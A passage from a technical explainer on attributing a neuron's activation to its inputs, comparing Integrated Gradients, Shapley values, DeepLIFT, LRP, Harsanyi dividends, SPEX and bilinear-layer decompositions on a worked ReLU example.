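In practice, one adds up the gradients at 20 to 300 points on the line and checks that the contributions sum to the change in output.

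In the running example, the pre-activation a fraction α of the way along the line is 4.5α − 2.8. This is negative until α reaches 0.622, so the gradient is zero up to that point. Over the remaining 37.8% of the line, the gradient for each input is its weight, so the contributions are the same as DeepLIFT's. The two methods agree for any single neuron, whatever its nonlinearity, because the average slope along the line is always the change in activation divided by the change in pre-activation. They can give different results in networks with several layers.

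### Averaging over orders

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Applied to a neuron, the method switches the inputs from their reference values to their actual values one at a time, records how much each switch changes the activation, and averages the results over every possible order. If v(S) is the activation when only the inputs in the set S have their actual values, then input i contributes

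Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order.

In the running example, only the order of inputs 1, 2 and 3 matters, because input 4 is off in both cases.

| Order | Input 1 adds | Input 2 adds | Input 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
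| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.717 | 0.617 | 0.367 |

Integrated Gradients divides the activation in proportion to the weights, but Shapley values also depend on where the neuron is relative to its threshold when each input is added. Input 1 never adds its full 2.0, because at least 0.3 of it always goes towards reaching the threshold. Input 2 adds its full 1.5 whenever it is added last, so its share is larger under Shapley values than under Integrated Gradients. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes Shapley values as the result of dividing each joint effect equally among the inputs that produce it.

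Computing exact Shapley values requires the activation for every subset of the inputs, and the number of subsets doubles with each additional input. Programs therefore usually estimate the values from a sample of the orders in which the inputs can be added. Sundararajan and colleagues add that the method evaluates the network on mixtures of the input and the reference that may be very different from the training data.

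An alternative that takes less computation is to remove one input at a time and record how far the activation falls. Removing input 1 lowers it by 1.7, input 2 by 1.5 and input 3 by 1.0. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that each fall is just one term of the Shapley sum, the one in which the input comes last. The falls add up to 4.2, which counts some of the activation more than once, because several inputs can each be responsible for the same part of it.

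### What the lists leave out

| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen nonlinearity | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 | −2.8 | 1.7 |
| Frozen, with the bias spread from the centre | 0.604 | 0.340 | 0.151 | 0.604 | none | 1.7 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) and Integrated Gradients | 0.756 | 0.567 | 0.378 | 0 | none | 1.7 |
| Shapley values | 0.717 | 0.617 | 0.367 | 0 | none | 1.7 |
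| Removing one input at a time | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 | none | 4.2 |

None of these lists contains the neuron's firing rule, which requires input 1 to be on, input 4 to be off and at least one of inputs 2 and 3 to be on. Another ReLU neuron, with weights of 0.756, 0.567 and 0.378 and no bias, gets the same Integrated Gradients contributions as the original when all three inputs are on, but it fires when any one of them is on. Similarly, a neuron that uses the original's Shapley values as weights has the same Shapley values but a different firing rule.

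The frozen and removal lists are more informative. The frozen list includes the bias, so one can add up the contributions of any group of active inputs and check whether the total is above zero. Removing input 1 reduces the activation to zero, which shows that the neuron cannot fire without it. Removing only input 2 or only input 3 does not, and only someone who knows that this is a single ReLU neuron could work out from 1.5 + 1.0 > 1.7 that at least one of them must be on. Neither list shows that input 4 must be off. If its weight were −1.0 instead of −2.0, both lists would be the same, but the neuron would also fire with all four inputs on.

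Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they have not addressed interactions between inputs or the logic of the network.

### Relevance propagation and inhibitory inputs

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with a network's output and passes it back layer by layer. Each neuron divides the amount it receives, its relevance, among its inputs in proportion to their contributions to its pre-activation. If zᵢⱼ is the contribution of input i to neuron j, and Rⱼ is the neuron's relevance, then input i receives

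Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

LRP's result depends on whether the denominator includes the bias. In the running example, the denominator is 1.7 with the bias, and LRP matches the frozen rule. Without the bias it is 4.5, and LRP matches DeepLIFT. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) proved in *Not Just A Black Box* that LRP with the bias included equals gradient times input in any ReLU network, because each neuron's denominator is then its own activation, which cancels in the product of the steps.

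When excitatory and inhibitory contributions nearly cancel, the denominator is small and the shares become very large. A common variant therefore handles the two kinds separately. It divides α times the relevance among the inputs with positive contributions and −β times the relevance among those with negative ones, where α − β = 1. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 ignores negative contributions. Szymanski and colleagues warn that choosing a rule because of the kind of explanation it produces risks confirmation bias.

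DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule puts the positive and negative changes in the pre-activation into separate groups and calculates Shapley values for the two groups as if each were a single input. It then divides each group's value among its members in proportion to their contributions to the pre-activation change.

The running example cannot show the difference, because the neuron never fires when input 4 is on. But if the bias were −2.3, the neuron would fire with an activation of 0.2 when all four inputs are on.

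| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen nonlinearity | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | −2.0 | −2.3 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) and Integrated Gradients | 0.160 | 0.120 | 0.080 | −0.160 | none |
| DeepLIFT (RevealCancel) | 0.533 | 0.400 | 0.267 | −1.000 | none |
| Shapley values | 0.375 | 0.292 | 0.208 | −0.675 | none |
| LRP with α = 1, β = 0 | 0.089 | 0.067 | 0.044 | 0 | none |

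All five rows add up to 0.2, but they differ greatly on input 4. Switching it off would raise the activation from 0.2 to 2.2, so it has a large inhibitory effect. RevealCancel and Shapley values show this fairly clearly, the Rescale rule makes the effect look small, and the positive-only version of LRP leaves it out.

Shrikumar and colleagues designed RevealCancel for cases such as a network that computes the smaller of two numbers as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). For inputs of 1 and 3 and a reference of zero, the Rescale rule and Integrated Gradients give all the credit to the 1, while RevealCancel and Shapley values give half to each. Crediting only the smaller input identifies the one that limits the output, but doesn't show that the output would be zero if the other input were zero. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

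A drawback of RevealCancel is that it may give credit to the positive and negative parts of small changes below a neuron's threshold, even when those changes are only noise. The Rescale rule ignores such noise.

### Gated neurons

A gated neuron multiplies two sums, so it is not linear even when its nonlinearity is frozen. If the two factors are 3 and 2, the activation is 6. The gradient for each factor is the value of the other, so gradient times input assigns 3 × 2 = 6 to the first factor and 2 × 3 = 6 to the second. Each figure is the amount of activation that would be lost if that factor were zero, but together they add up to 12.

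To keep the total credit the same from layer to layer, Arora and colleagues use the half rule, which divides the gradient by two at each multiplication. Each factor then gets 3, and the total is again 6. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with a reference of zero also give 3 to each factor.

Each input's contribution then includes its effects through both factors. Suppose input A adds 2 to the first sum and −1 to the second, while input B adds 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and there are no biases. If the nonlinearity is a ReLU on the first sum, A contributes ½(2 × 2 + 3 × (−1)) = 0.5 and B contributes ½(1 × 2 + 3 × 3) = 5.5. A's contribution is small because its negative effect through the second sum offsets most of its positive effect through the first.

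The equal split depends on a reference of zero. The 2016 version of DeepLIFT gives a more general formula, in which each factor's contribution is its change from its reference times the average of the other factor's reference and actual values. If the factors are 3 and 2 and both references are 1, the activation rises by 5, of which the first factor gets 2 × 1.5 = 3 and the second gets 1 × 2 = 2. If the first factor's reference is 3 and the second's is zero, the second factor gets all 6.

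### Axioms

Since nobody knows the true division of an activation, researchers have tried to justify rules by their general properties, or axioms. Three are especially common:

- Completeness: the contributions add up to the difference between the activation and its value at the reference.
- Symmetry: two inputs get equal credit if swapping them never changes the output and they have the same values in both the input and the reference.
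- Insensitivity to unused inputs: an input gets no credit if the output never depends on it.

| Rule | Completeness | Symmetry | No credit for unused inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | only for ReLU, with the bias counted | yes | yes |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | yes | single neurons only | single neurons only |
| LRP with α = 1, β = 0 | yes, unless a positive bias takes a share | single neurons only | single neurons only |
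| Integrated Gradients | yes | yes | yes |
| Shapley values with a fixed reference | yes | yes | yes |
| Removing one input at a time | no | yes | yes |

DeepLIFT's difficulties come from its failure to meet another axiom, implementation invariance, which requires equal contributions for any two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues compare networks of this form:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

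g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The outputs of f and g are always equal. With inputs of 3 and 1 and a reference of zero, both outputs are 1, and Integrated Gradients gives contributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for each function. DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for f, but 2 and −1 for g. If we subtract g from f, we get a network whose output is always zero, yet DeepLIFT gives −0.5 to x₁ and 0.5 to x₂. This example shows that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule is not implementation-invariant, although Sarpong and Commey list it as such.

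Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give different answers, although each has been proved to be the only method that meets certain axioms. The proofs cover different classes of method. Sundararajan and colleagues show that Integrated Gradients is the only symmetric method that follows a single path from the reference to the input. Shapley values average over many paths, each changing one input at a time. The proof for Shapley values also assumes that one has already decided what it means for an input to be absent. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) makes this point and finds that different decisions lead to qualitatively different results.

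Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, think the usual axioms are too restrictive. They prove that requiring completeness without a reference leads to a contradiction. For example, no input affects a neuron whose output is always 1, so all the contributions must be zero, but they must also add up to 1.

They also prove that when a model is nearly linear, any method that is complete, insensitive to unused inputs and linear must stay close to gradient times input. A method is linear if its contributions for a sum of two models are the sums of its contributions for each. The result constrains little for a ReLU neuron near its threshold, where the slope changes abruptly. In the running example, gradient times input assigns input 1 a contribution of 2.0, while Integrated Gradients assigns it 0.756.

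### The impossibility theorems

A method can meet all of these axioms and still be a poor guide to what would happen if an input changed slightly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for every complete and linear method, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used family of methods based on Shapley values. They call a method linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's contribution depends only on its own function.

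Suppose two models each have one input, with a value of 1 and a reference value of 0. In the first model, the output rises steadily from 0 to 1. In the second, it rises from 0 to 1.2 as the input goes from 0 to 0.8, and then falls to 1 as the input reaches 1. Completeness requires the input's contribution to be 1 in both models, but a slight increase in the input raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

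The general theorem shows that for any behaviour near the actual input and any value of the contribution, some model has both. Behaviour near the actual input does not constrain the model between there and the reference, so its output can change over that range by whatever amount the contribution requires. The contribution alone is therefore not enough to tell reliably whether the output is increasing, decreasing or flat near the actual input. In the worst case, a test based on contributions is no better than random guessing at distinguishing any two of these.

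The proof requires the reference to lie outside the neighbourhood of interest, and the set of possible models to be flexible enough to include such cases. Bilodeau and colleagues show that most neural networks meet the second condition. They also prove that for simple models of the form axⁿ − x, with a random coefficient a and mild conditions on the reference, the contribution and the local effect have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time. In their experiments with trained networks, SHAP and Integrated Gradients usually performed close to random guessing on such questions.

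The theorems do not show that the contributions divide the change from the reference incorrectly. They also do not apply to linear models, or rule out using the gradient to predict the effect of very small changes. One can always answer questions about larger changes by running the model repeatedly. For ten inputs, and a model whose output never changes faster than its inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether a 5% change in the inputs can alter the output by more than 1%. This test would never raise a false alarm and would detect over 90% of real effects.

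A single ReLU neuron is also too simple for the theorem to apply, because its activation cannot rise and then fall as one input increases. If Integrated Gradients gives positive credit to an input that is above its reference, raising that input further cannot lower the activation. It can in a gated neuron, such as the earlier one that detects a total of 5, ReLU(x + y − 4.5) × (5.5 − x − y). Its activation is 0.21 when the total is 5.2. Integrated Gradients gives positive inputs positive credit when the reference is zero, but increasing either input lowers the activation.

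Other impossibility results make different assumptions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs fail even on some very simple functions of correlated inputs, and that scores for groups of inputs can avoid the problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. The Lean proof checker has verified the proof. It relies on there being equally good models that rank the inputs differently, so the result matters less for a neuron whose weights are already fixed.

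### Choosing the reference

Defenders of these methods reply that different references answer different questions. According to *The Explanation Game* (2019), people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and the alternative they have in mind should determine the reference. Shrikumar and colleagues likewise advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against. Their own references were a blank background for handwritten digits and average base frequencies for DNA.

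The choice of reference matters because Integrated Gradients gives no credit to an input that equals its reference. With a black image as the reference, a black pixel gets no credit even if the network relies on it. For medical data, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) recommends a reference that shows what the same patient's data would look like without the disease. With a perfect reference, only the diseased parts get credit, and closer approximations to it give tighter limits on the error.

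Many programs use an average over the training data instead. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) objects that there may be no real case with the average output, so it can be a strange thing to compare with. Correlated inputs are also a problem, because if two inputs are always equal in the data, a method that changes only one of them tests cases that never occur. Filling in missing inputs with values that are likely given the others avoids this, but then an input that the model does not use can get credit because it is correlated with one that the model uses. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) argues that accounting for correlations in this way is better for explaining the wider system that the data come from, and that ignoring them is better for explaining the model itself.

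In the running example, a different reference can show parts of the firing rule that the all-off reference does not. To explain why the neuron fired given that input 1 was on, we use a reference with only input 1 on. DeepLIFT then gives 1.02 to input 2, 0.68 to input 3 and nothing to input 1. To explain why the neuron fired when it would have been silent with input 4 on, we use a reference that matches the actual input except that input 4 is on. DeepLIFT then gives the full 1.7 to the absence of input 4.

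The three minimal changes that stop this neuron from firing are switching input 1 off, switching input 4 on, and switching inputs 2 and 3 off together. Comparing the actual case with all three of these reference cases gives the complete firing rule. But finding the reference cases requires already knowing which combinations of inputs make the neuron fire, or searching for them.

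## Measuring the effect of inputs acting together

One number per input doesn't show the neuron's firing rule, so some researchers instead assign each set of inputs the part of the activation that appears only when all inputs in the set are present. These joint effects add up to the activation, and with the right reference, one can read the firing rule from them. However, n inputs form 2ⁿ sets, so much of the research is about finding the few joint effects that matter.

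### The Harsanyi dividend

The standard measure of a joint effect is the Harsanyi dividend, which John Harsanyi published in 1963 as part of a theory of bargaining. Let v(T) be the activation when the inputs in T have their actual values and all others have their reference values. The dividend of a set S is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself. For two inputs, this is the activation with both present, minus the activation with each one alone, plus the activation with neither. In general, a set's dividend is the activation that the set produces minus the dividends of all the smaller sets inside it.

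In the running example, input 4 does not change from the all-off reference used earlier, so every set containing it has a dividend of 0.

| Inputs on | ReLU activation | ReLU dividend | Step output | Step dividend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1 | −1 |

The dividend of 0.8 for all three inputs comes from the threshold. With only input 1 on, the pre-activation is −0.8. If input 2 or input 3 is added alone, 0.8 of its contribution goes to bringing the pre-activation up to zero, but if both are added, only 0.8 of their combined contribution does. The activation with all three on is therefore 0.8 higher than the sum of the two pairs' dividends. The neuron still fires when either input 2 or input 3 is off, so the 0.8 doesn't mean that it needs all three inputs.

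The step unit has the same firing rule, but its dividend for the three inputs is −1. Inputs 1 and 2 are enough for an output of 1, and so are inputs 1 and 3, so each of these pairs has a dividend of 1. The two dividends add up to 2, but the output with all three inputs is still 1, so the dividend for the three must be −1. A negative joint effect can thus be a sign of redundancy. It can also be larger in magnitude than the output. With a bias of −2.3, any two of the three inputs make the step unit fire, so each pair has a dividend of 1 and the three together have a dividend of −2.

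The smallest sets with non-zero dividends show which inputs the neuron needs. If the activation is zero at the reference, and a set has a non-zero dividend while none of its proper subsets does, the neuron fires for that set but not for any smaller part of it. In the table, these sets are {1, 2} and {1, 3}, which would be the neuron's minimal sufficient sets if they also required input 4 to be off.

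The condition "input 4 off" is missing because the reference already has input 4 off. If the reference instead has input 4 on and inputs 1, 2 and 3 off, "input 4 off" becomes a condition like the others. The dividends of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.8 then belong to the same three sets with "input 4 off" added, and all other dividends are 0. The two smallest of these sets are the minimal sufficient sets that the search through the weights found. For a single neuron with on/off inputs, the smallest sets match the minimal sufficient sets whenever the reference is the worst case, with excitatory inputs off and inhibitory inputs on.

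### Sharing joint effects among their members

An input's Shapley value is the sum of its equal shares in all the joint effects it takes part in:

φ(i) = Σ I(S) / |S|

where the sum runs over the sets that contain i. For the ReLU neuron, input 1 gets half of 0.7, half of 0.2 and a third of 0.8, which gives the 0.717 found earlier by averaging over orders. For the step unit, the shares are 0.667, 0.167 and 0.167. Again, the list does not show that inputs 2 and 3 can replace each other.

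Shapley interaction indices apply the same idea to sets. The basic version gives a set T its own dividend plus a share, I(S) / (|S| − |T| + 1), of the dividend of every larger set S that contains it. For the step unit, {1, 2} and {1, 3} get 0.5 each and {2, 3} gets −0.5, so this index does show that inputs 2 and 3 are substitutes. But for the ReLU neuron, which has the same firing rule, {2, 3} gets +0.4. These values also count some of the activation more than once. The Shapley–Taylor index avoids this by fixing a maximum set size and dividing the dividends of larger sets among their subsets of that size. With a maximum of two, the ReLU neuron's three pairs get 0.967, 0.467 and 0.267, which add up to 1.7.

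In *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) compared these measures on functions with known joint effects, such as x₁x₃ + x₃x₄x₅ + x₄x₆. For each measure, they took the sets of inputs with the largest values and scored their overlap with the true sets, where 1 is a perfect match. Dividends scored 1.00 on both collections of functions tested, while the basic Shapley interaction index scored 0.61 and 0.99. On two networks trained to imitate similar functions, dividends scored 0.97 and 0.98, and the index scored 0.87 and 0.90. These test functions favour dividends, because a product of on/off inputs has a single non-zero dividend by definition.

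### Alternatives

Dividends describe inputs that must all be present, which makes them a clumsy way to describe alternatives. If a neuron outputs 1 whenever at least one of two inputs is on, each input has a dividend of 1 and the pair has −1. With ten alternatives, all 1,023 non-empty sets have a dividend of 1 or −1. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, therefore also use an OR version, in which an effect appears as soon as any member of the set is present:

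I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(all inputs except those in T)

The neuron with ten alternatives then has a single OR effect of 1, for the set of all ten. The OR effect of one input is how much the activation falls when only that input is removed, so the ReLU neuron's single-input OR effects are the 1.7, 1.5 and 1.0 from the last section.

The rule in the running example, "input 1 and (input 2 or input 3)", combines both kinds of relationship. As a step unit, the neuron can be written with three non-zero AND effects or with three non-zero OR effects, which are 1 for input 1, 1 for {2, 3} and −1 for all three inputs. As a ReLU neuron, it still has three non-zero AND effects, but all seven of its OR effects are non-zero. How simple the neuron looks therefore depends on whether its joint effects are written as ANDs or ORs.

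Chen and colleagues split a network's output into two parts and explain one with AND effects and the other with OR effects. Many splits are possible, because "x or y" always equals x + y minus "x and y". They use an optimiser to look for the split with the smallest total effect, but different starting points can give different splits. In two runs on the same sentence and the same BERT language model, only 21% of the 100 strongest effects were the same.

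### How many joint effects matter

Any function of n on/off inputs has 2ⁿ dividends that reproduce its output exactly for every combination of inputs. Because this is a mathematical identity, it provides no information about neural networks. A research group led by Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University makes the stronger claim that nearly all the dividends are close to zero in trained networks.

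In a 2021 paper, Ren, Li and colleagues masked parts of the input to small language, image and tabular-data networks, and computed the dividends of the network's final output. They found that 10 to 100 joint effects were usually enough to approximate the output on all the masked versions of an input. In a network that classified sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, some of these effects pointed to the causes of errors. For example, the words "she was" counted against a sentence in which they were correct.

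The group's 2023 paper, by Ren and colleagues, extended the experiments to the language models OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B. They took 1,000 sentences and treated ten words in each as the inputs, so each sentence had 1,024 masked versions and as many joint effects. They counted an effect as salient if it was more than 5% of the size of the largest one. On average, about 29 effects were salient for OPT, 51 for LLaMA and 30 for Aquila, or 3% to 5% of the 1,024. The counts varied widely, with a standard deviation of 52 for OPT.

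They also proved that joint effects must be sparse under three conditions:

- sets above a certain size have no joint effects
- the average output rises as more of the input becomes visible
- the average output does not fall too steeply as more of the input is masked

Under these conditions, the joint effects of all sets of a given size have a limited sum, so only a limited number can exceed a fixed threshold, unless large positive and negative effects cancel in the sum. For the three language models, the proof gives an upper limit of about 180 to 290 salient effects, several times more than the experiments found. Between 85% and 90% of sentences met the second condition. The rest had a larger number of salient effects, with averages of 43 to 80, but these effects were still sparse.

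Sparsity can fail even for a single neuron. The earlier step unit, with 20 inputs of weight 1 and a threshold of 9.5, has a non-zero dividend for each of the 616,666 sets of ten or more inputs. The largest dividend, for all 20 inputs, is 92,378, although the neuron's output is only 1. The 5% rule would keep 6,196 sets, each with at least 16 members, and discard the 184,756 minimal sufficient sets, whose dividends are all 1. This neuron violates the first condition, so it does not contradict the proof. Ren and colleagues list other exceptions, including outputs that depend on whether the number of active inputs is odd or even, outputs that vary periodically, and alternatives among many inputs.

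A threshold can also hide part of a simple rule. If the weight of input 3 in the running example were 0.82 instead of 1.0, inputs 1 and 3 would still make the neuron fire, but its activation would be only 0.02. That is 2.5% of the largest dividend, so the 5% rule would treat this sufficient set as noise.

Like Shapley values, dividends require runs on unnatural inputs. Of the 1,024 versions of each sentence, 638 have at least half of the ten words masked, and a model's response to such a text may depend on how it handles gaps. The proof assumes that the network handles them well. The sparsity of the joint effects also depends partly on the value used to mask an input. Ren, Li and colleagues started with each input's average value and then adjusted it slightly to make the effects sparser, which succeeded. They also acknowledge that the method is far from efficient. With 20 inputs it needs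 about a million runs, which is why the language-model experiments used only ten words.

### Are sparse joint effects concepts?

Zhang's group describes salient joint effects as "concepts" or "primitives" that a network has learned. In one of their examples, the words in "raining cats and dogs" have a joint effect towards the meaning of heavy rain, which disappears if any one of them is missing. But a short list of effects can reproduce a network's outputs without corresponding to steps in its computation. For instance, two lists that split the effects differently between AND and OR can fit the same outputs while having little in common.

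Noise makes this problem worse. A dividend for k inputs is a sum of 2ᵏ outputs with alternating signs, so if each output has a small independent error, the variance of the dividend doubles with every added input. With ten inputs, the variance is 1,024 times that of a single output. Effects that involve many inputs are therefore the least reliable, although they most resemble a complex concept.

Chen and colleagues accept that sparsity is not enough, and argue that a joint effect is a faithful concept only if it also appears in other networks trained for the same task. Earlier evidence was mixed. Ren, Li and colleagues trained pairs of five-layer networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and measured the overlap between their joint effects on a scale where 1 means identical. The overlap was between 0.25 and 0.40 with ordinary training, and higher when they trained the networks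 to resist deliberately misleading inputs.

The 2024 method chooses the AND/OR split for several networks at once, with a penalty that favours effects they share. Chen and colleagues tested it on two sizes of BERT, on LLaMA and OPT-1.3B, and on two image networks with different designs. It found more shared effects than a search for sparsity alone, and effects that involved few inputs were more likely to be shared. Some of the increase is expected because the method optimises for agreement between networks. Sharing also seems to be the wrong test for explaining one particular network, which may use a pattern that no other network has learned.

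### Joint effects among hundreds of inputs

In the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", the words "never" and "fails" are positive only as a pair, but methods that credit inputs individually give each word positive credit. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) describes a way to find such combinations among as many as 1,000 inputs without checking every set.

SPEX replaces dividends with Fourier coefficients. The coefficient of a set compares a model's average output when an even number of the set's members are masked with its average output when an odd number are. One can convert these coefficients into dividends, Shapley values or OR effects, but they are much less sensitive to noise. The method assumes that few coefficients are large and that these involve few inputs. It finds them in three stages:

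1. Run the model on a structured selection of 2⁸ masked inputs. This adds the coefficients together in 256 groups, and because few of them are large, many groups contain only one large coefficient.
2. Repeat the runs with shifted masks. Each shift reverses the sign of a coefficient or leaves it alone, depending on which inputs belong to its set. The pattern of signs therefore identifies the set, and an error-correcting code of the kind used in digital communications recovers it even if some signs are wrong.
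3. Subtract each coefficient found from the other groups that contain it, which may leave another large coefficient on its own, and continue until no more appear.

With three such selections and about 5 × log n shifts for n inputs, SPEX needs roughly 20,000 model runs for 100 inputs and roughly 30,000 for 1,000 inputs.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX with DistilBERT on film reviews, and with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles and questions that involve counting or arithmetic. On long inputs, SPEX predicted the model's output on new masked versions up to 20% better than methods that score each input separately. In one 128-sentence input, SPEX's strongest three-way effect was among the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. When a vision-language model described a picture of a dog playing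 with a basketball, the dog and the ball had a positive joint effect, while parts of the dog had negative joint effects because they were redundant.

Tens of thousands of runs are still too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts the number about tenfold by using a further regularity. When a set has a large Fourier coefficient, the subsets that leave out one of its members usually do too. Among the largest coefficients in 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, this held for more than 80% of such subsets on average.

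The method masks inputs at random, runs the model, and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the model's output. These are small decision trees trained in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. Since a tree checks one input after another, it builds larger combinations out of smaller ones. A simple procedure converts the trees exactly into Fourier coefficients, and about 200 of these are enough to preserve the trees' accuracy. For 100 inputs, the experiments would use about 1,300 to 5,300 model runs.

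Butler and colleagues used the same three kinds of text task, with up to 512 words per input, and added a task of matching images to captions. ProxySPEX predicted outputs on masked inputs about 15% to 25% better than LASSO, a linear method that credits single inputs and sets most of the credits to zero. Masking the inputs that ProxySPEX ranked as most influential changed the output over 20% more than masking LASSO's choices. ProxySPEX did worse on artificial functions in which large sets of inputs mattered but their subsets did not.

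The regularity it relies on is limited evidence about how models work, because it can appear even when smaller sets of inputs do nothing on their own. If an output depends only on whether three inputs are all present, it has a single non-zero dividend, but its eight Fourier coefficients are all equal in magnitude. A network that only detected complete combinations would therefore show the same hierarchy.

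Like the Shanghai experiments, these studies explain a model's final output. In one test, Butler and colleagues treated 96 attention heads as the inputs, switched off random subsets, and measured the model's accuracy on history questions. One could record an internal neuron's activation instead. For a neuron's direct inputs, one would not need to run the model, because the weights give the activation for every combination.

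### Neurons designed to have simple joint effects

Another option is to design a network whose neurons have simple joint effects from the start. In *HarsanyiNet*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) build each internal neuron so that its activation is zero if any of the neurons feeding into it is zero. Masking any of the network inputs it depends on therefore sets its activation to zero, and its only non-zero dividend is the one for all of those inputs together. The final output is a weighted sum of these neurons, so sharing each neuron's weighted activation equally among the inputs it depends on gives exact Shapley values from one run of the network. The running example would need three such neurons, for {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. The joint effects belong to internal neurons only because the design forces them to, so they are not evidence about ordinary networks.

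A bilinear layer is much closer to the layers in current language models. It consists of gated neurons without the nonlinearity, so each activation is simply the product of two weighted sums. Multiplying out the product gives

(w·x)(v·x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢvⱼxᵢxⱼ

With a reference of zero, each input has an individual effect of wᵢvᵢxᵢ², and each pair has a joint effect of (wᵢvⱼ + wⱼvᵢ)xᵢxⱼ. Larger sets have no joint effect. If the sums have biases, one can treat them as the weights of an extra input that is always 1. One can therefore compute every joint effect exactly from the weights, without masking.

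In the earlier gated neuron, input A added 2 to the first sum and −1 to the second, and input B added 1 and 3, so the activation was 3 × 2 = 6. A's own effect is 2 × (−1) = −2, B's is 1 × 3 = 3, and their joint effect is 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5. The half rule gave A 0.5 and B 5.5, which is each input's own effect plus half the joint effect. A's small contribution doesn't show that A lowers the activation on its own and raises it when B is present.

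Sharkey (2023) explained in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* why ReLU layers do not allow this. One must already know whether a ReLU neuron fires to find the multiplier that the frozen rule uses for it. In a bilinear neuron, the multiplier is the other weighted sum, which splits among the inputs as usual.

A list of exact pairwise effects can still be too long to read. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained image classifiers with one bilinear layer and up to 512 inputs to it, which form over 130,000 pairs. They chose an output, such as the score for the digit 5, and collected its pairwise weights in a matrix Q. Using a standard technique called eigendecomposition, they rewrote the score as

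xᵀQx = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

Each eigenvector e is a pattern of weights over the inputs, and its eigenvalue λ determines how strongly a match with the pattern raises or lowers the score. The sum of the patterns' contributions exactly equals the original score. It has at most 512 terms, and no term involves more than one pattern. A single bilinear neuron needs only two terms, because pq = ¼(p + q)² − ¼(p − q)².

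Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive patterns matched the horizontal stroke at the top in different positions, and the next two matched the lower part of the digit. Negative patterns matched signs of other digits, such as an upward curve at the top right. Keeping only a handful of patterns per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The strongest patterns were similar across training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 (1 means identical). This similarity is better evidence of a stable structure than the masking experiments, although it comes from much simpler networks.

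Because each match is squared, an image and its negative have the same effect. Pearce and colleagues used this in a test with a network that had learned to answer "true" for images resembling either a particular handwritten 1 or its negative. One eigenvector, which they computed from the weights without any images, was enough to perform the task.

They also applied the method to internal features of a language model and found a small circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next token after a negation such as "not". A few eigenvectors often predicted a feature's activation well. The method requires a model trained with bilinear layers, because the nonlinearity in most gated neurons makes the pairwise expansion inexact. In their comparison, language models with bilinear layers performed as well as those with standard gated neurons for the same training time, and slightly worse for the same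 amount of data.

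## Small networks whose task is known

Nobody knows in advance which combinations of inputs an ordinary trained network relies on, so it is hard to check whether a decomposition has found them. Some researchers therefore study small networks on tasks where they know the right combinations. They can list the contributions to each neuron exactly and then check whether the list shows what the network computes.

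### Every pair at once

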